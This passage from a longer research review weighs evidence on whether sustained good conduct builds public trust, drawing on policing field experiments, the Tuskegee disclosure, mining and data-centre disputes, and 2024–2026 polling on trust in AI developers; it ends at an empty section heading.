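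Secrecy may also have improved the inspections, since a manager will probably describe a near miss more frankly if the description won't appear in a newspaper. An industry could get some of both benefits by publishing each company's rating while keeping the interviews behind it private.

Membership of an industry programme is evidence that a firm is careful only if careless firms are less likely to belong. Suppose that half the firms in an industry are careful, and that 80% of the careful firms and 60% of the careless ones join a programme. The probability that a member is careful is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%, compared with 50% for a firm picked at random. If the programme expels careless firms until only 10% of them are members, the probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If careless firms are more likely to join, as heavy polluters were with Responsible Care, membership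 is weak evidence that a firm is careless.

When every firm belongs to a shared programme, as in the nuclear industry, the public can't use membership to tell good firms from bad ones. It has to rely on the programme to raise the standards of the worst members, which requires real penalties and some way to see that the programme imposes them. Without these, the programme mostly helps its worst members look better than they are.

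AI developers may share a reputation, as the nuclear companies did, but they would find it harder to copy the institute. In the 1980s, most US power companies had regional monopolies, so an engineer who inspected another company's reactor was not visiting a competitor. An engineer from one AI developer who inspected another's unreleased model would see a rival's most valuable secrets.

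## Can patient good conduct raise trust across a whole community?

Siemens and Severn Trent Water each changed many things at once, and nobody surveyed the public before and after to see whether trust had increased. Studies of police forces provide better evidence. Several forces have let researchers randomly choose which homes or districts would get friendlier policing, and the researchers then surveyed the residents. Like an AI developer, a police force also has power over many people who seldom deal with it directly.

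### Ten minutes at the door

*A field experiment on community policing and police legitimacy* (Peyton, Sierra-Arévalo and Rand, 2019) tested whether one short police visit changes what people think of the police. In New Haven, Connecticut, uniformed officers knocked on the doors of randomly chosen homes and explained at once that nobody was in trouble. They talked with residents for about ten minutes, asked for their views on policing and the neighbourhood, and left a business card with a work phone number written on it.

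The researchers had already recruited 2,013 registered voters for what looked like a general survey about the city and politics, so that people would not connect the questions with the visit. They assigned 1,007 of these voters to receive a visit, and the officers spoke to 412 of them. Three days later, the visit had raised attitudes to the police by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among the people the officers spoke to. The gain was about 11 points for Black residents and 6 for white residents, whose attitudes had differed by only 5 points before the visits. The gain was largest among people who had started with the lowest opinion of the police.

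The gain was large for a ten-minute visit. It was still statistically significant after 21 days, though the published test statistics imply that it had shrunk by roughly a third. Nobody measured it after that. The visits had little effect on trust in the city government, so the goodwill apparently didn't extend beyond the police.

Only about 4% of the voters invited by the university completed the first survey, and people who answer such a letter may also be easier to win over at the door. Friendly visits are also easy for a police force to arrange, even one that mistreats people at traffic stops, so the visit was better evidence of an officer's manners than of the force's integrity. The experiment tested the effect of a first good encounter, but testing whether trust grows gradually would require measuring how much later encounters add.

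### When nobody follows up

Blair, Weinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime*, came closer to testing patient good conduct. They worked with police in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda on local programmes that combined meetings with residents, foot patrols, hotlines and work on problems residents raised. The programmes lasted from 6 to 17 months, in areas with about 9 million residents. The researchers then surveyed 18,382 citizens and 874 officers.

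Trust in the police hardly changed. Residents' overall view of the police was 0.051 standard deviations higher where the programme ran, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.075). If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 20, that would be about one point. By the researchers' rule of thumb, the trial was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than 0.08 standard deviations, or 1.6 points on that scale. Crime and police abuse did not fall, and residents were no more willing to report crimes.

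The table shows the share of residents in each place who trusted the police, and how many residents of the programme areas had come across the programme's meetings. In the Philippines, the programme relied mainly on small-group conversations during patrols.

| Place | Trusted the police | Had heard of meetings | Had attended one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Catarina, Brazil | 79% | 8% | 6% |
| Medellín, Colombia | 47% | 37% | 8% |
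| Monrovia, Liberia | 46% | 41% | 31% |
| Sheikhupura, Pakistan | 23% | 5% | not asked |
| Sorsogon, Philippines | 86% | 25% | 16% |
| Rural Uganda | 62% | 45% | 35% |

A few of the secondary measures were exceptions. For example, residents in Liberia and Pakistan had a better opinion of the officers' intentions. But the change in Pakistan was 1.3 standard deviations, which is hard to believe when only 5% of residents had heard of the meetings.

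Blair and colleagues suggest that the effort failed because senior officers gave it low priority, staff changed often, and there was little money to act on what residents said. In Pakistan, the police followed up fewer than a quarter of the problems that the residents' forums selected. The law prevented them from acting on many of the rest, including domestic abuse. One officer complained that the head of the station ignored the problems brought to the office "instead of helping us implement the agreed actions".

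Pakistani officers changed posts every month on average. In the Philippines, only 54% of officers were still in the same post after 11 months. In the Ugandan study areas, one in ten police stations received a monthly fuel allowance.

The trial therefore tested a programme meant to produce good conduct more than it tested good conduct itself. Someone who reports a problem and hears nothing back has had no good experience to learn from. The same programme might still work in a force with the money and incentives to carry it out, or it might need several years. The result is still discouraging, because these forces had volunteered and their leaders had seemed committed. A company that announces a community programme may find it just as hard to keep up.

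The two trials also conflict less than their titles suggest. The 7-point gain in New Haven was among people whom officers had met. Across the five places with attendance figures, an average of 19% of residents had attended a meeting. If attending had raised their opinion by 7 points and nobody else's had changed, the average would have risen by 0.19 × 7, or about 1.3 points. That is close to the one-point figure given above, though the comparison depends on the assumed standard deviation and does not account for any meetings in the areas without the programme.

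There was little sign that community policing benefited people who never came to a meeting, though its supporters had expected it to do so through word of mouth and better behaviour by the police. The gain in New Haven also shrinks, from 7 points among the people reached to about 3 when averaged over everyone assigned a visit. A developer that wins over everyone who attends its public meetings may therefore hardly change opinion in the town.

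### How a breach shows in behaviour

News of a breach can reach people who have never dealt with the institution. On 6 February 2005, the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* reported that police officers had severely beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, more than three months earlier. In *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2016) used emergency calls to study how the city responded.

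They had a good reason to study behaviour. In an earlier survey by Bobo and Thompson, about nine in ten Americans, Black and white, said they would call the police after a burglary, but only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take them seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents. People may call police they distrust because they have nobody else to call.

Desmond and colleagues compared the number of calls after the story with the number predicted from the earlier trend, allowing for recorded crime and the time of year. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls to report crime over the next year than expected, a drop of roughly 17%. Just over half of the missing calls were from Black neighbourhoods. Calls about car accidents did not fall, so a general problem with the emergency line probably doesn't explain the drop.

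In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob showed that the finding depended on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same analysis showed no statistically significant fall in calls. An extreme value at the end of a series can bend a fitted curve a long way. The raw number of calls had stayed steady around the date of the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020). They dropped the unusual week and added a control for temperature. Crime normally rises as the weather warms, so steady calls in spring could mean that people were reporting a smaller share of crimes. In the new analysis, calls fell below the expected level and returned to it within a few months. The reply describes this as highly consistent with the original result, but that overstates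 the agreement, since the original paper had put the effect at over a year. A control added after a critic has found a problem also deserves less confidence than one planned in advance, so the Milwaukee study is at best evidence of a short dip in calls.

The number of emergency calls depends both on how much crime there is and on how willing people are to report it. Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2023), in *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence*, tried to separate the two by dividing the number of emergency calls routed to the police in 13 US cities by the number of gunshots that microphones detected. Cities where people thought worse of the police had fewer calls per gunshot, while the number of calls alone was unrelated to opinion of the police.

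After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020, 911 calls per gunshot fell by about half. They stayed low for the rest of the year and had still not recovered by April 2021, when a jury convicted the officer, Derek Chauvin. The fall was similar in mostly Black, mostly Hispanic and mostly white neighbourhoods. Calls per gunshot also fell after the killing of Michael Brown in 2014, by a similar amount, but there was little sign of a fall after killings that attracted less attention.

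The ratio of calls to gunshots can also mislead, because most emergency calls have nothing to do with gunfire. Detected shots more than doubled after the murder, so the ratio would have fallen sharply even if everyone had kept calling as before. Two other results make loss of trust a more convincing explanation. Total calls fell by nearly a quarter while gunfire was rising, and crime victims who had not gone to the police more often cited mistrust or fear of harassment as the reason. The pandemic and the protests still make 2020 hard to interpret.

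### A breach that may have lasted decades

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, most of whom had syphilis. It told them it was treating them but withheld penicillin long after the drug had become the standard treatment. The Associated Press exposed the study in 1972.

Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, asked whether the news kept other Black men away from doctors. They expected the news to matter most to people who resembled the victims, so they made three comparisons at once: before and after 1972, between Black men aged 45 to 74 and other groups of that age, and between places near Tuskegee and those further away. The last comparison helps rule out causes that affected all older Black men in the country equally.

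Being one standard deviation closer to Tuskegee was associated with about 1.3 fewer doctor contacts a year for these men relative to white men, and one fewer relative to Black women, a reduction of 20–30%. They were also less likely to enter hospital but stayed longer when they did, which is consistent with waiting until they were very ill. From death records, Alsan and Wanamaker estimated that the disclosure cut Black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, or up to 1.5 years in their 2018 journal version.

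The economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the evidence in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* and rejected the finding on deaths. He considers mistrust after Tuskegee plausible but concludes that the analysis rests on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods. The claim about life expectancy depends on the most steps, since the news had to create mistrust, the mistrust had to keep men from seeing doctors, and the missed visits had to shorten their lives.

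The direct evidence on mistrust comes from a 1998 survey, in which Black men living closer to Tuskegee were more suspicious of doctors. The 1972 disclosure may have caused mistrust that lasted 26 years, but without a similar survey from before 1972, we can't tell whether these men were already more suspicious by then.

If both effects are real, the effect of Tuskegee may have lasted longer than the one in Milwaukee partly because people can put off seeing a doctor more easily than they can do without the police. A man who avoids doctors for 20 years also has no good appointments to weigh against the news. Alsan and Wanamaker build this into their theory, in which people with more experience of medical care, such as veterans and women who have given birth in hospital, react less to the disclosure.

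### Consent beyond the permit

People who live beside a mine can't avoid it as easily as patients can avoid a doctor, and mining companies have had to think about residents' consent for decades. Even when a government permits a mine, neighbours who hate it can block the road or take the company to court. In 1997 James Cooney, an executive at the Canadian company Placer Dome, began using the term *social licence to operate*, meaning continuing acceptance by the people who live with a project. Nobody issues this licence, and a community can withdraw it at any time.

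It can be expensive for a company when a community withdraws its support. Franks and colleagues (2014) estimated in *Conflict translates environmental and social risk into business costs* that a mining project worth several billion dollars loses about $20 million for each week that conflict delays production. Losses of that size give a company a reason to keep its promises even if it doesn't care about its neighbours.

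In *The Paths to Social Licence to Operate*, Moffat and Zhang (2014) proposed a model of why communities accept mining and tested it on survey answers from people in an Australian mining region. People trusted the mining company more if they thought its procedures were fair, which includes listening to residents and letting them influence decisions, and if their contact with its staff had been good. They trusted it less if they thought mining had harmed local services such as housing and roads. People who trusted the company more were also more accepting of the mine.

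In the model, perceived fairness affects acceptance through trust, so the size of this effect is the effect of fairness on trust multiplied by the effect of trust on acceptance. For example, if one extra point of perceived fairness goes with 0.4 points more trust, and one extra point of trust goes with 0.6 points more acceptance (both numbers are invented), then one extra point of fairness adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 points of acceptance through trust. A company that consults people carefully gains little acceptance if they don't come to trust it, perhaps because it has broken its word before.

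This model would explain why a respectful ten-minute visit improved opinion in New Haven but meetings that produced no results in Pakistan did not. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence from either trial, because researchers did not randomly assign fair treatment. Residents who already trust a company may describe a public meeting as fair, while their suspicious neighbours describe the same meeting as a sham. People may also accept a mine because it employs half the town, even if they don't trust the company.

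### Towns asked to host data centres

A town depends less on a data centre in that way. A data centre employs few people once it is built, though it may pay a lot of tax. It also uses a lot of electricity and sometimes a lot of water, and residents worry about their bills, their wells and the noise.

In early 2026, several companies made promises about these costs. In January Microsoft promised, in a plan called *Community-First AI Infrastructure*, to pay enough for electricity that its data centres would not raise residents' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask for cuts in local property taxes. OpenAI made a similar promise on electricity the same month, and said each site in Stargate, its data-centre programme, would have its own community plan, shaped by local concerns. In February Anthropic promised to pay in full for the grid upgrades its data centres need. In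 March seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House pledge to cover the cost of their own power.

These promises are more specific than an apology or a statement of values, but residents can't easily check the one about electricity. If a household's bill rises by $12 a month, the cause could be the data centre, the price of gas or repairs after a storm. A regulator with access to the utility's accounts can estimate each share, so trust in the promise depends partly on trust in the regulator. A company could make the promise easier to check by signing a public contract that sets its rates and obliges it to pay for new power lines even if it later leaves. Water use is simpler to measure, but a promise to replenish water helps a town much more if the water returns to the river or aquifer it came from.

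Residents had already been resisting data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of US projects that faced delay or cancellation amid local opposition in the second quarter of 2025. In a poll that year by the news outlet Heatmap, 44% of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby. Neither figure measures trust directly, since someone can believe what a company says and still not want a data centre near their home.

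Both figures also predate the promises, so they can't show whether the promises worked. They do suggest that a sceptical resident might see a company's offer to pay for its electricity, made after towns had begun turning projects away, as just a way to get a permit. Keeping the promise after the site is running, when the town has lost most of its bargaining power, would be better evidence of integrity.

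Several of the disputes were also about procedure. In Tucson, Arizona, local officials had signed agreements that kept them from naming the company behind a proposed data centre, reportedly Amazon. The city council unanimously rejected the plan in August 2025. In Memphis, Tennessee, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines beside its data centre for about a year before it had an air permit for any of them. xAI argued that temporary turbines were exempt, but people living nearby had no say while the turbines ran.

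In two cases from the autumn of 2025, companies responded very differently to a refusal. Microsoft dropped its plan for a data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another location. In Saline Township, Michigan, the board voted 4–1 against rezoning farmland for a data centre. The landowners and the property company Related Digital sued the township, which settled within weeks. OpenAI and Oracle then announced the site as part of Stargate.

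The settlement included money for local causes such as farmland preservation and fire services. If Moffat and Zhang are right, this money will not make up for overriding the vote, and residents may keep distrusting the project even if their bills never rise. But a company that gives up a site also gains little trust, because it then has no neighbours there to see how it behaves.

It is also unclear whom the people of Saline Township would be trusting. They deal with a property company and an electricity utility, and may never meet anyone from OpenAI. If a cooling fan keeps them awake, they will complain to whoever answers the phone at the site. That person may have no authority to replace the fan, much as the officer in Pakistan could record residents' problems but couldn't get the head of the station to act on them.

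## Has trust in AI developers grown as use of AI has spread?

If good experience gradually builds trust, a public that uses AI more every year should come to trust the companies behind it, unless something else lowers that trust. The most detailed evidence on Americans comes from Morning Consult, which asks people how much they trust a brand "to do the right thing". They can answer a lot, some, not much, not at all, or no opinion. Laughlin reports the average for ten AI brands.

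Average net trust was 6.2 points in January 2025, rose to 12.1 in October and fell to 8.5 in April 2026. The share of adults who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Trust and use therefore rose together for much of 2025, as predicted, but after October trust fell while use kept growing.

The table shows where nine of the ten brands stood in March and April 2026, in percentages of US adults, and how many points of net trust each had gained or lost since April 2025.

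| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Net trust | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38 | 15 | 47 | +23 | +6.0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37 | 16 | 47 | +21 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 23 | 44 | +9 | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38 | 30 | 32 | +8 | −5.0 |
| Perplexity | 20 | 12 | 68 | +8 | −5.4 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 9 | 73 | +8 | +1.4 |
| Character.AI | 21 | 15 | 64 | +6 | −2.5 |
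| DeepSeek | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 | −1.5 |
| xAI | about 9 | 11 | 80 | about −2 | −5.5 |

Including the tenth brand, Apple Intelligence (+1.2), the brands lost an average of about 1.4 points. Measured from January 2025, the average brand gained 2.3 points, so whether trust grew depends on the starting month. The list also mixes developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with products, such as Gemini and Copilot.

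On average, 58% of people had no opinion of a brand, 25% trusted it and 17% distrusted it. Among the 42% with an opinion, about 60% trusted the brand and 40% distrusted it, which gives a net trust of 0.42 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 8.4 points. If the share with an opinion rose to 60% and the split stayed the same, net trust would reach 12 points, close to the October peak, even if nobody who already had an opinion changed it. Some of the rise in 2025 may therefore have come from brands becoming better known, rather than more trusted by the people who knew them.

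The later fall is harder to explain that way, because few people lose an opinion once they have one. Either some people turned against the brands, or most of those who formed a view over the winter formed an unfavorable one.

Many Americans know the products better than the companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. In a Morning Consult poll a few months earlier, 73% expressed no opinion of Anthropic itself.

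The direction of the Morning Consult series is more reliable than its exact level. Another chart in the same report puts average net trust for March and April at 11.7, with no explanation of why that is higher than 8.5.

Laughlin also ranks AI tenth for distrust among 198 categories of brand. AI can rank that high and still have positive net trust because Americans seldom distrust brands. xAI is the fifth most distrusted of about 3,200 brands, yet only 37% of the Americans who have heard of it distrust it.

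### The same questions, asked again

Surveys that repeat a question word for word are especially useful here, because a single poll can't show whether trust is growing. Pew Research Center (2026) asked twice how much confidence people had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a yearly survey, run with Bentley University, on how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Laughlin repeated a question about the technology itself: "In general, how much do you trust AI, if at all?"

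For data beyond the United States, Stanford HAI reproduces an Ipsos series from about 30 countries that includes the statement "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data".

| Survey | What people judged | Answer counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | US companies | A great deal or quite a bit of confidence | 8% (August 2024) | 8% (February 2026) |
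| Gallup | Businesses that use AI | Trust a lot or some | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Laughlin | AI | Trust a lot or some | 44% (August 2025) | 37% (May 2026) |
| Stanford HAI | Companies that use AI, worldwide | Agree | 50% (2023) | 48% (2025) |

None of the four measures rose between these dates. Gallup's figure rose and then partly fell, as those for Morning Consult's brands did, and in 2026 it was still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels. But "businesses" includes a bank that screens loans with AI as well as the company that built the model, so Gallup's figure only loosely measures trust in developers.

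Pew Research Center's two surveys come closest to testing the prediction, because they asked about both companies that develop AI and people's experience with AI. The share of adults who reported using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. The real growth was probably larger, because the earlier survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which includes those who tried one once and gave up, while the later survey asked whether they ever do.

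Confidence in AI companies had not changed as use spread, even though most users said chatbots helped them. In February 2026, 61% of users said chatbots helped their productivity and 9% said chatbots hurt it. On how informed they were, 58% said chatbots helped and 10% said chatbots hurt.

This is weaker evidence against the prediction than it first appears. About 16 in every 100 adults became users between the two surveys. If becoming a user made a person 10 percentage points more likely to have at least some confidence in the companies, the national figure would rise by 0.16 × 10, or 1.6 points. The actual figure rose by 1 point, from 32% to 33%. Averaging across all adults dilutes a modest effect on new users, as averaging diluted the effect of police visits in New Haven. A gain of 50 points per new user would still have been visible, because it would have raised the national figure by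 8 points.

The two dates also fall on either side of the October 2025 peak. Confidence could have risen and fallen again in between.

### AI, its makers and their leaders

Survey results depend on the question as much as on the date. In May 2026, Laughlin asked whether various groups could be trusted to use AI responsibly, and AI companies had a net score of −14. A few weeks earlier, the average AI brand scored +8.5. Part of the gap may arise because someone who has never heard of Perplexity can give no opinion of it but still have a firm view of "AI companies".

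Trust in the leaders of AI companies is lower still. In the same survey, 12% of adults agreed that these leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, while 28% agreed that people who are not trustworthy run these companies. *Key finding* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33% of US adults had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests in November 2026, a lower share than for any other group in the survey. The difference between 12% and 33% doesn't show a rise in trust, because the second question covers the whole technology industry and asks people to choose a level of confidence, which is easier than endorsing a flattering statement.

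Trust in the information a chatbot provides is different from trust in its developer. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) asked 1,090 US adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half trusted it at least somewhat, including 5% who trusted it a lot. Adults under 30 were among the most trusting, at 55%, and those aged 30 to 44 were the least trusting, at 42%.

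Morning Consult's brand scores put those generations in the opposite order. Millennials, most of whom were in their thirties or early forties, gave the brands a net score of 17.7, while Generation Z gave them 4.1. The age bands don't match exactly, and Generation Z trusts most consumer brands less than older generations do. Even so, young adults used AI the most, with 73% using it in their personal lives, and they were unusually unwilling to trust the brands although they were fairly willing to believe AI's answers.

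When YouGov (2026) asked Americans in spring 2026 how they felt about advances in AI, the most common answers were cautious (54%) and concerned (47%). These answers don't directly measure trust in developers, since a person who feels cautious about AI may still trust a company that develops it carefully.

Half of adults in Britain used AI every week by autumn 2026, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, despite worries about privacy and trust. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found that most Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, though tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, puts that share at three in five.

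Another British survey by YouGov asked people how their trust in AI had changed over the past year. It had risen for 20%, fallen for 24% and stayed the same for half. People may misremember how much they trusted something a year ago. Morning Consult's repeated surveys show that net trust in ChatGPT rose by 4.6 points in Britain between April 2025 and April 2026. Both results can be right, since YouGov asked about AI in general and Morning Consult about a single product.

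### Two and a half years of Reddit posts

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines what people say about generative AI unprompted, rather than in answer to pollsters' questions. It uses 230,576 posts from 39 Reddit forums, dating from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to June 2025. Five people read each of 2,690 posts and marked whether it expressed trust, distrust, both or neither. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, then labelled the whole collection.

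It labelled 31% of the posts as trust, 26% as distrust and 41% as neither. These shares changed little over time. In most months, trust made up roughly 30–35% of posts and distrust 20–30%, with brief changes around major releases.

Trust's small lead is uncertain. Among the 2,227 posts on which a majority of the human readers agreed, distrust led by 44% to 36%. The model also recognised only 15% of the test posts that people had marked as expressing both trust and distrust, so mixed feelings are probably more common than its estimate of 1%. Despite both problems, the finding that trust and distrust are roughly balanced still holds.

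Models improved enormously over those two and a half years, so the steady balance is a little surprising. People may judge a tool against what they have become used to, in which case a better model can still disappoint someone who has come to expect more. In one post, a user complained that GPT-4 had begun to misread simple prompts that had always worked.

In the posts Pessianzadeh and colleagues studied, personal experience was the main reason for both trust and distrust. Posts that gave the companies as a reason were more common on the distrusting side. This fits the survey pattern, in which people credit the tool when it works and think about its maker mainly when they object to something. But the study measured attitudes to generative AI itself, and very few of the trusting posts mentioned integrity. It also counted posts rather than people, so one user could appear many times.

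### Countries where trust is rising

Americans trust AI unusually little, though they are not alone. Laughlin compares net trust in ChatGPT across 28 countries and finds that it ranges from 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India to 18.0 in the United States, 11.2 in Britain and 3.0 in Canada. Trust in ChatGPT may differ from trust in OpenAI, the company that develops it.

The changes between April 2025 and April 2026 differ too. The table shows six of the 15 countries with figures for both products.

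| Country | Change in net trust: ChatGPT | Change in net trust: Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| India | +9.9 | +22.3 |
| Brazil | +8.2 | +29.3 |
| South Korea | +4.9 | +26.2 |
| United Kingdom | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| United States | −1.4 | +6.0 |
| Australia | −6.5 | +3.2 |

Trust in ChatGPT fell only in the United States, Canada and Australia, and trust in Gemini rose in all 15 countries. Trust in both products rose in Britain, which does not fit well with Laughlin's description of the distrust as a problem of the English-speaking world. Where trust in Gemini rose by more than 20 points in a year, much of the gain probably came from people hearing of it for the first time.

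Japan provides the strongest evidence for the prediction that trust grows with use. The shares of Japanese people using ChatGPT and Gemini each rose by more than 15 percentage points in a year, and net trust in both rose closely alongside use.

Use and trust also go together across countries at a single point in time. In Melbourne Business School's survey of 47 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia regularly used AI at work, and trust was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it regularly at work and 40–48% trusted it. The survey ran online, and its Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. It also can't show whether use led to trust, trust led to use, or fast-growing economies encouraged both.

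### Why use can grow without trust

People can use AI because it is convenient without trusting the companies that make it. Some of the growth in use also came at work, where employers often choose the tools. In NORC's surveys, the share of Americans using AI daily at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, 23% of adults agreed that AI companies are forcing their products on consumers.

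Convenience explains why people can use AI without trusting it, but it can't explain why trust began to fall in late 2025, since AI did not become more convenient that October in a way that would make people resent it. The surveys also don't show how much of the growth in use people chose. To find out, a pollster would have to ask users whether they could easily have avoided the AI they used last week.

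Newcomers may also be more doubtful than the early enthusiasts. Among Americans who did not use chatbots in February 2026, 54% told Pew Research Center that worry about their personal information was a major reason for not using them, and 45% said the same of doubts about accuracy. If some of these people start using chatbots anyway, average trust among users will fall even if nobody changes their mind.

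Trust in AI can fall among both users and non-users while the share of all adults who trust it stays the same. Suppose that 30 adults in 100 use AI and 70% of them trust it, while 20% of the other 70 do. Then 20 of the non-users, 35% of whom trust AI, start using it. Trust among users falls from 70% to 56%, because (21 + 7)/50 = 0.56. Trust among non-users also falls, from 20% to 14%, because the people who started using AI were more trusting than those who didn't. The total number who trust AI remains 35 in 100.

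Sceptical new users cannot explain the American figures either, because Morning Consult, Gallup and Pew Research Center all survey users and non-users together. When someone starts using AI, the overall result doesn't change unless that person's opinion does. Some people must therefore have become less trusting between October 2025 and April 2026, or formed unfavourable first opinions.

People who use AI more often are more likely to trust it, but this does not show that use builds trust. In November 2025, 80% of daily users trusted information from AI, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. NORC takes this as a sign that trust and use reinforce each other.

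If people who take up AI acquired the average trust of the group they join, the growth in use since April would by itself have raised the national figure from about 43% to 50%. If people instead took up AI because they already had more trust, that growth would have added nothing. NORC asked about trust only once, so its data cannot show which happened. But in Morning Consult's polling, trust in AI fell 7 points over the following months, while use was still growing. If use does build trust on that scale, something else outweighed it.

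### Bad news and fears about work

Laughlin suggests that the turn in the series may be explained by events that coincided with it, including reports of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, incidents involving privacy and mental health, and the spread of deepfakes. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025, just after the peak in brand trust, and 64% said they feared that AI would cause job losses. This was the most common fear in every state.

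Such fears also grew among adults under 30, the age group whose trust fell most. According to Gallup, the share of them who expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade rose from 62% in 2025 to 75% in 2026. Over the same year, the share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Adults under 30 have the most experience of AI, so a simple account in which trust grows with good experience would have predicted that their trust would rise.

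Comparisons across countries support the same conclusion. In the Ipsos data that Stanford HAI reproduces, trust in ChatGPT rose in Japan, South Korea and India, where more than 60% of people expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminates. It fell in the United States and Canada, where about two-thirds of people expected AI to eliminate jobs. These are only five countries, and they differ in many other ways.

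However, bad news about the industry did not lower trust in every brand. Trust in Gemini rose 6 points in the United States while the public was reading the same headlines. People can also evidently become more anxious about AI and more trusting of a product at the same time. In India, the share of people who said AI products make them nervous rose 14 points between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed, yet trust in ChatGPT there grew over the following year.

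The national surveys show that the fall came after October 2025 and was steep among young people. They can't separate the effect of job fears from that of the other bad news, because it all came at the same time.

### Democrats and Republicans

Americans' trust in AI brands has also become partisan. Democrats' average net trust fell from a peak above 12 points in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' held near 18. Axios found a similar divide in company reputations. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

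Democrats' trust in the AI industry peaked nine months after President Trump took office in January 2025, so the timing doesn't fit the simplest explanation for its decline, that Democrats turned against an industry he had embraced. If party loyalty played a role, some later event must have triggered the decline.

Democrats are also too few to account for the whole fall. In Pew Research Center's survey, about 27% of adults called themselves Democrats and 28% Republicans. If Democrats' net trust fell by about 5 points and Republicans' stayed level, Democrats contributed 0.27 × 5, or about 1.4 points, to an overall fall of 3.6. The other 2.2 points would have to come from the remaining 45% of adults, so their net trust would also have fallen by about 5 points. This estimate is rough, since Morning Consult's sample may have a different party mix, but it suggests that independents lost about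 as much trust in AI as Democrats did.

Gallup's figures differ on which party's trust changed. The share of Republicans who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35%, the largest fall of any political group, though Republicans remained the most trusting. A Republican may like OpenAI but still dislike how an employer or insurer uses its software.

Party and age are also hard to separate, because young voters lean left and worry most about entry-level jobs. A survey would have to compare young Republicans with young Democrats to tell whether party or job prospects matter more.

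Anthropic is an exception to the partisan pattern. Its reputation differed by only 1 point between the parties in 2026, even after its quarrel with the Trump administration. Companies with smaller partisan gaps generally had better reputations overall, so a company's own conduct may still have some effect on its reputation.

### Governments that could vouch for developers

Few Americans trust the government to regulate AI well, so its oversight gives them little reason to trust AI developers. In Morning Consult's survey, the federal government's net score for using AI responsibly was −28, twice as negative as the AI companies' score. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively fell from 7% to 5% between August 2024 and February 2026, while the share with none rose from 21% to 26%.

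Comparing countries gives this explanation some support. Across the 22 countries in both Morning Consult's ChatGPT table and Stanford HAI's figures on trust in governments to regulate AI responsibly, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.68, where 1 is a perfect match. Indonesia, India and Mexico are high on both, and the United States, Canada and Britain are low on both. But people in some countries give more favourable answers to almost any survey question, and that alone would produce a correlation.

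Distrust of government may therefore help explain why American trust in AI is low, but it explains the recent changes less well. Between Pew Research Center's two surveys, confidence in the government to regulate AI fell while confidence in the companies stayed the same.

In Japan, only 32% of people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the second-lowest share of the 30 countries after the United States, yet trust in both ChatGPT and Gemini rose as more people used them. Gemini benefited from its link to Google Search, the most trusted brand in Japan. ChatGPT had no comparable parent brand, so its gain is better evidence that a product can win trust through use even where few people trust the government to regulate AI.

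## Does good experience with a model make people trust its maker?

For a good product to build trust in its maker, users have to come to trust the product and then extend some of that trust to the company. National surveys reveal little about either step, because they sample different people each time and rarely ask the same person about both the product and the company. A few smaller studies have followed users for weeks or months, but nearly all of them measure only trust in the product.

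### The same users over time

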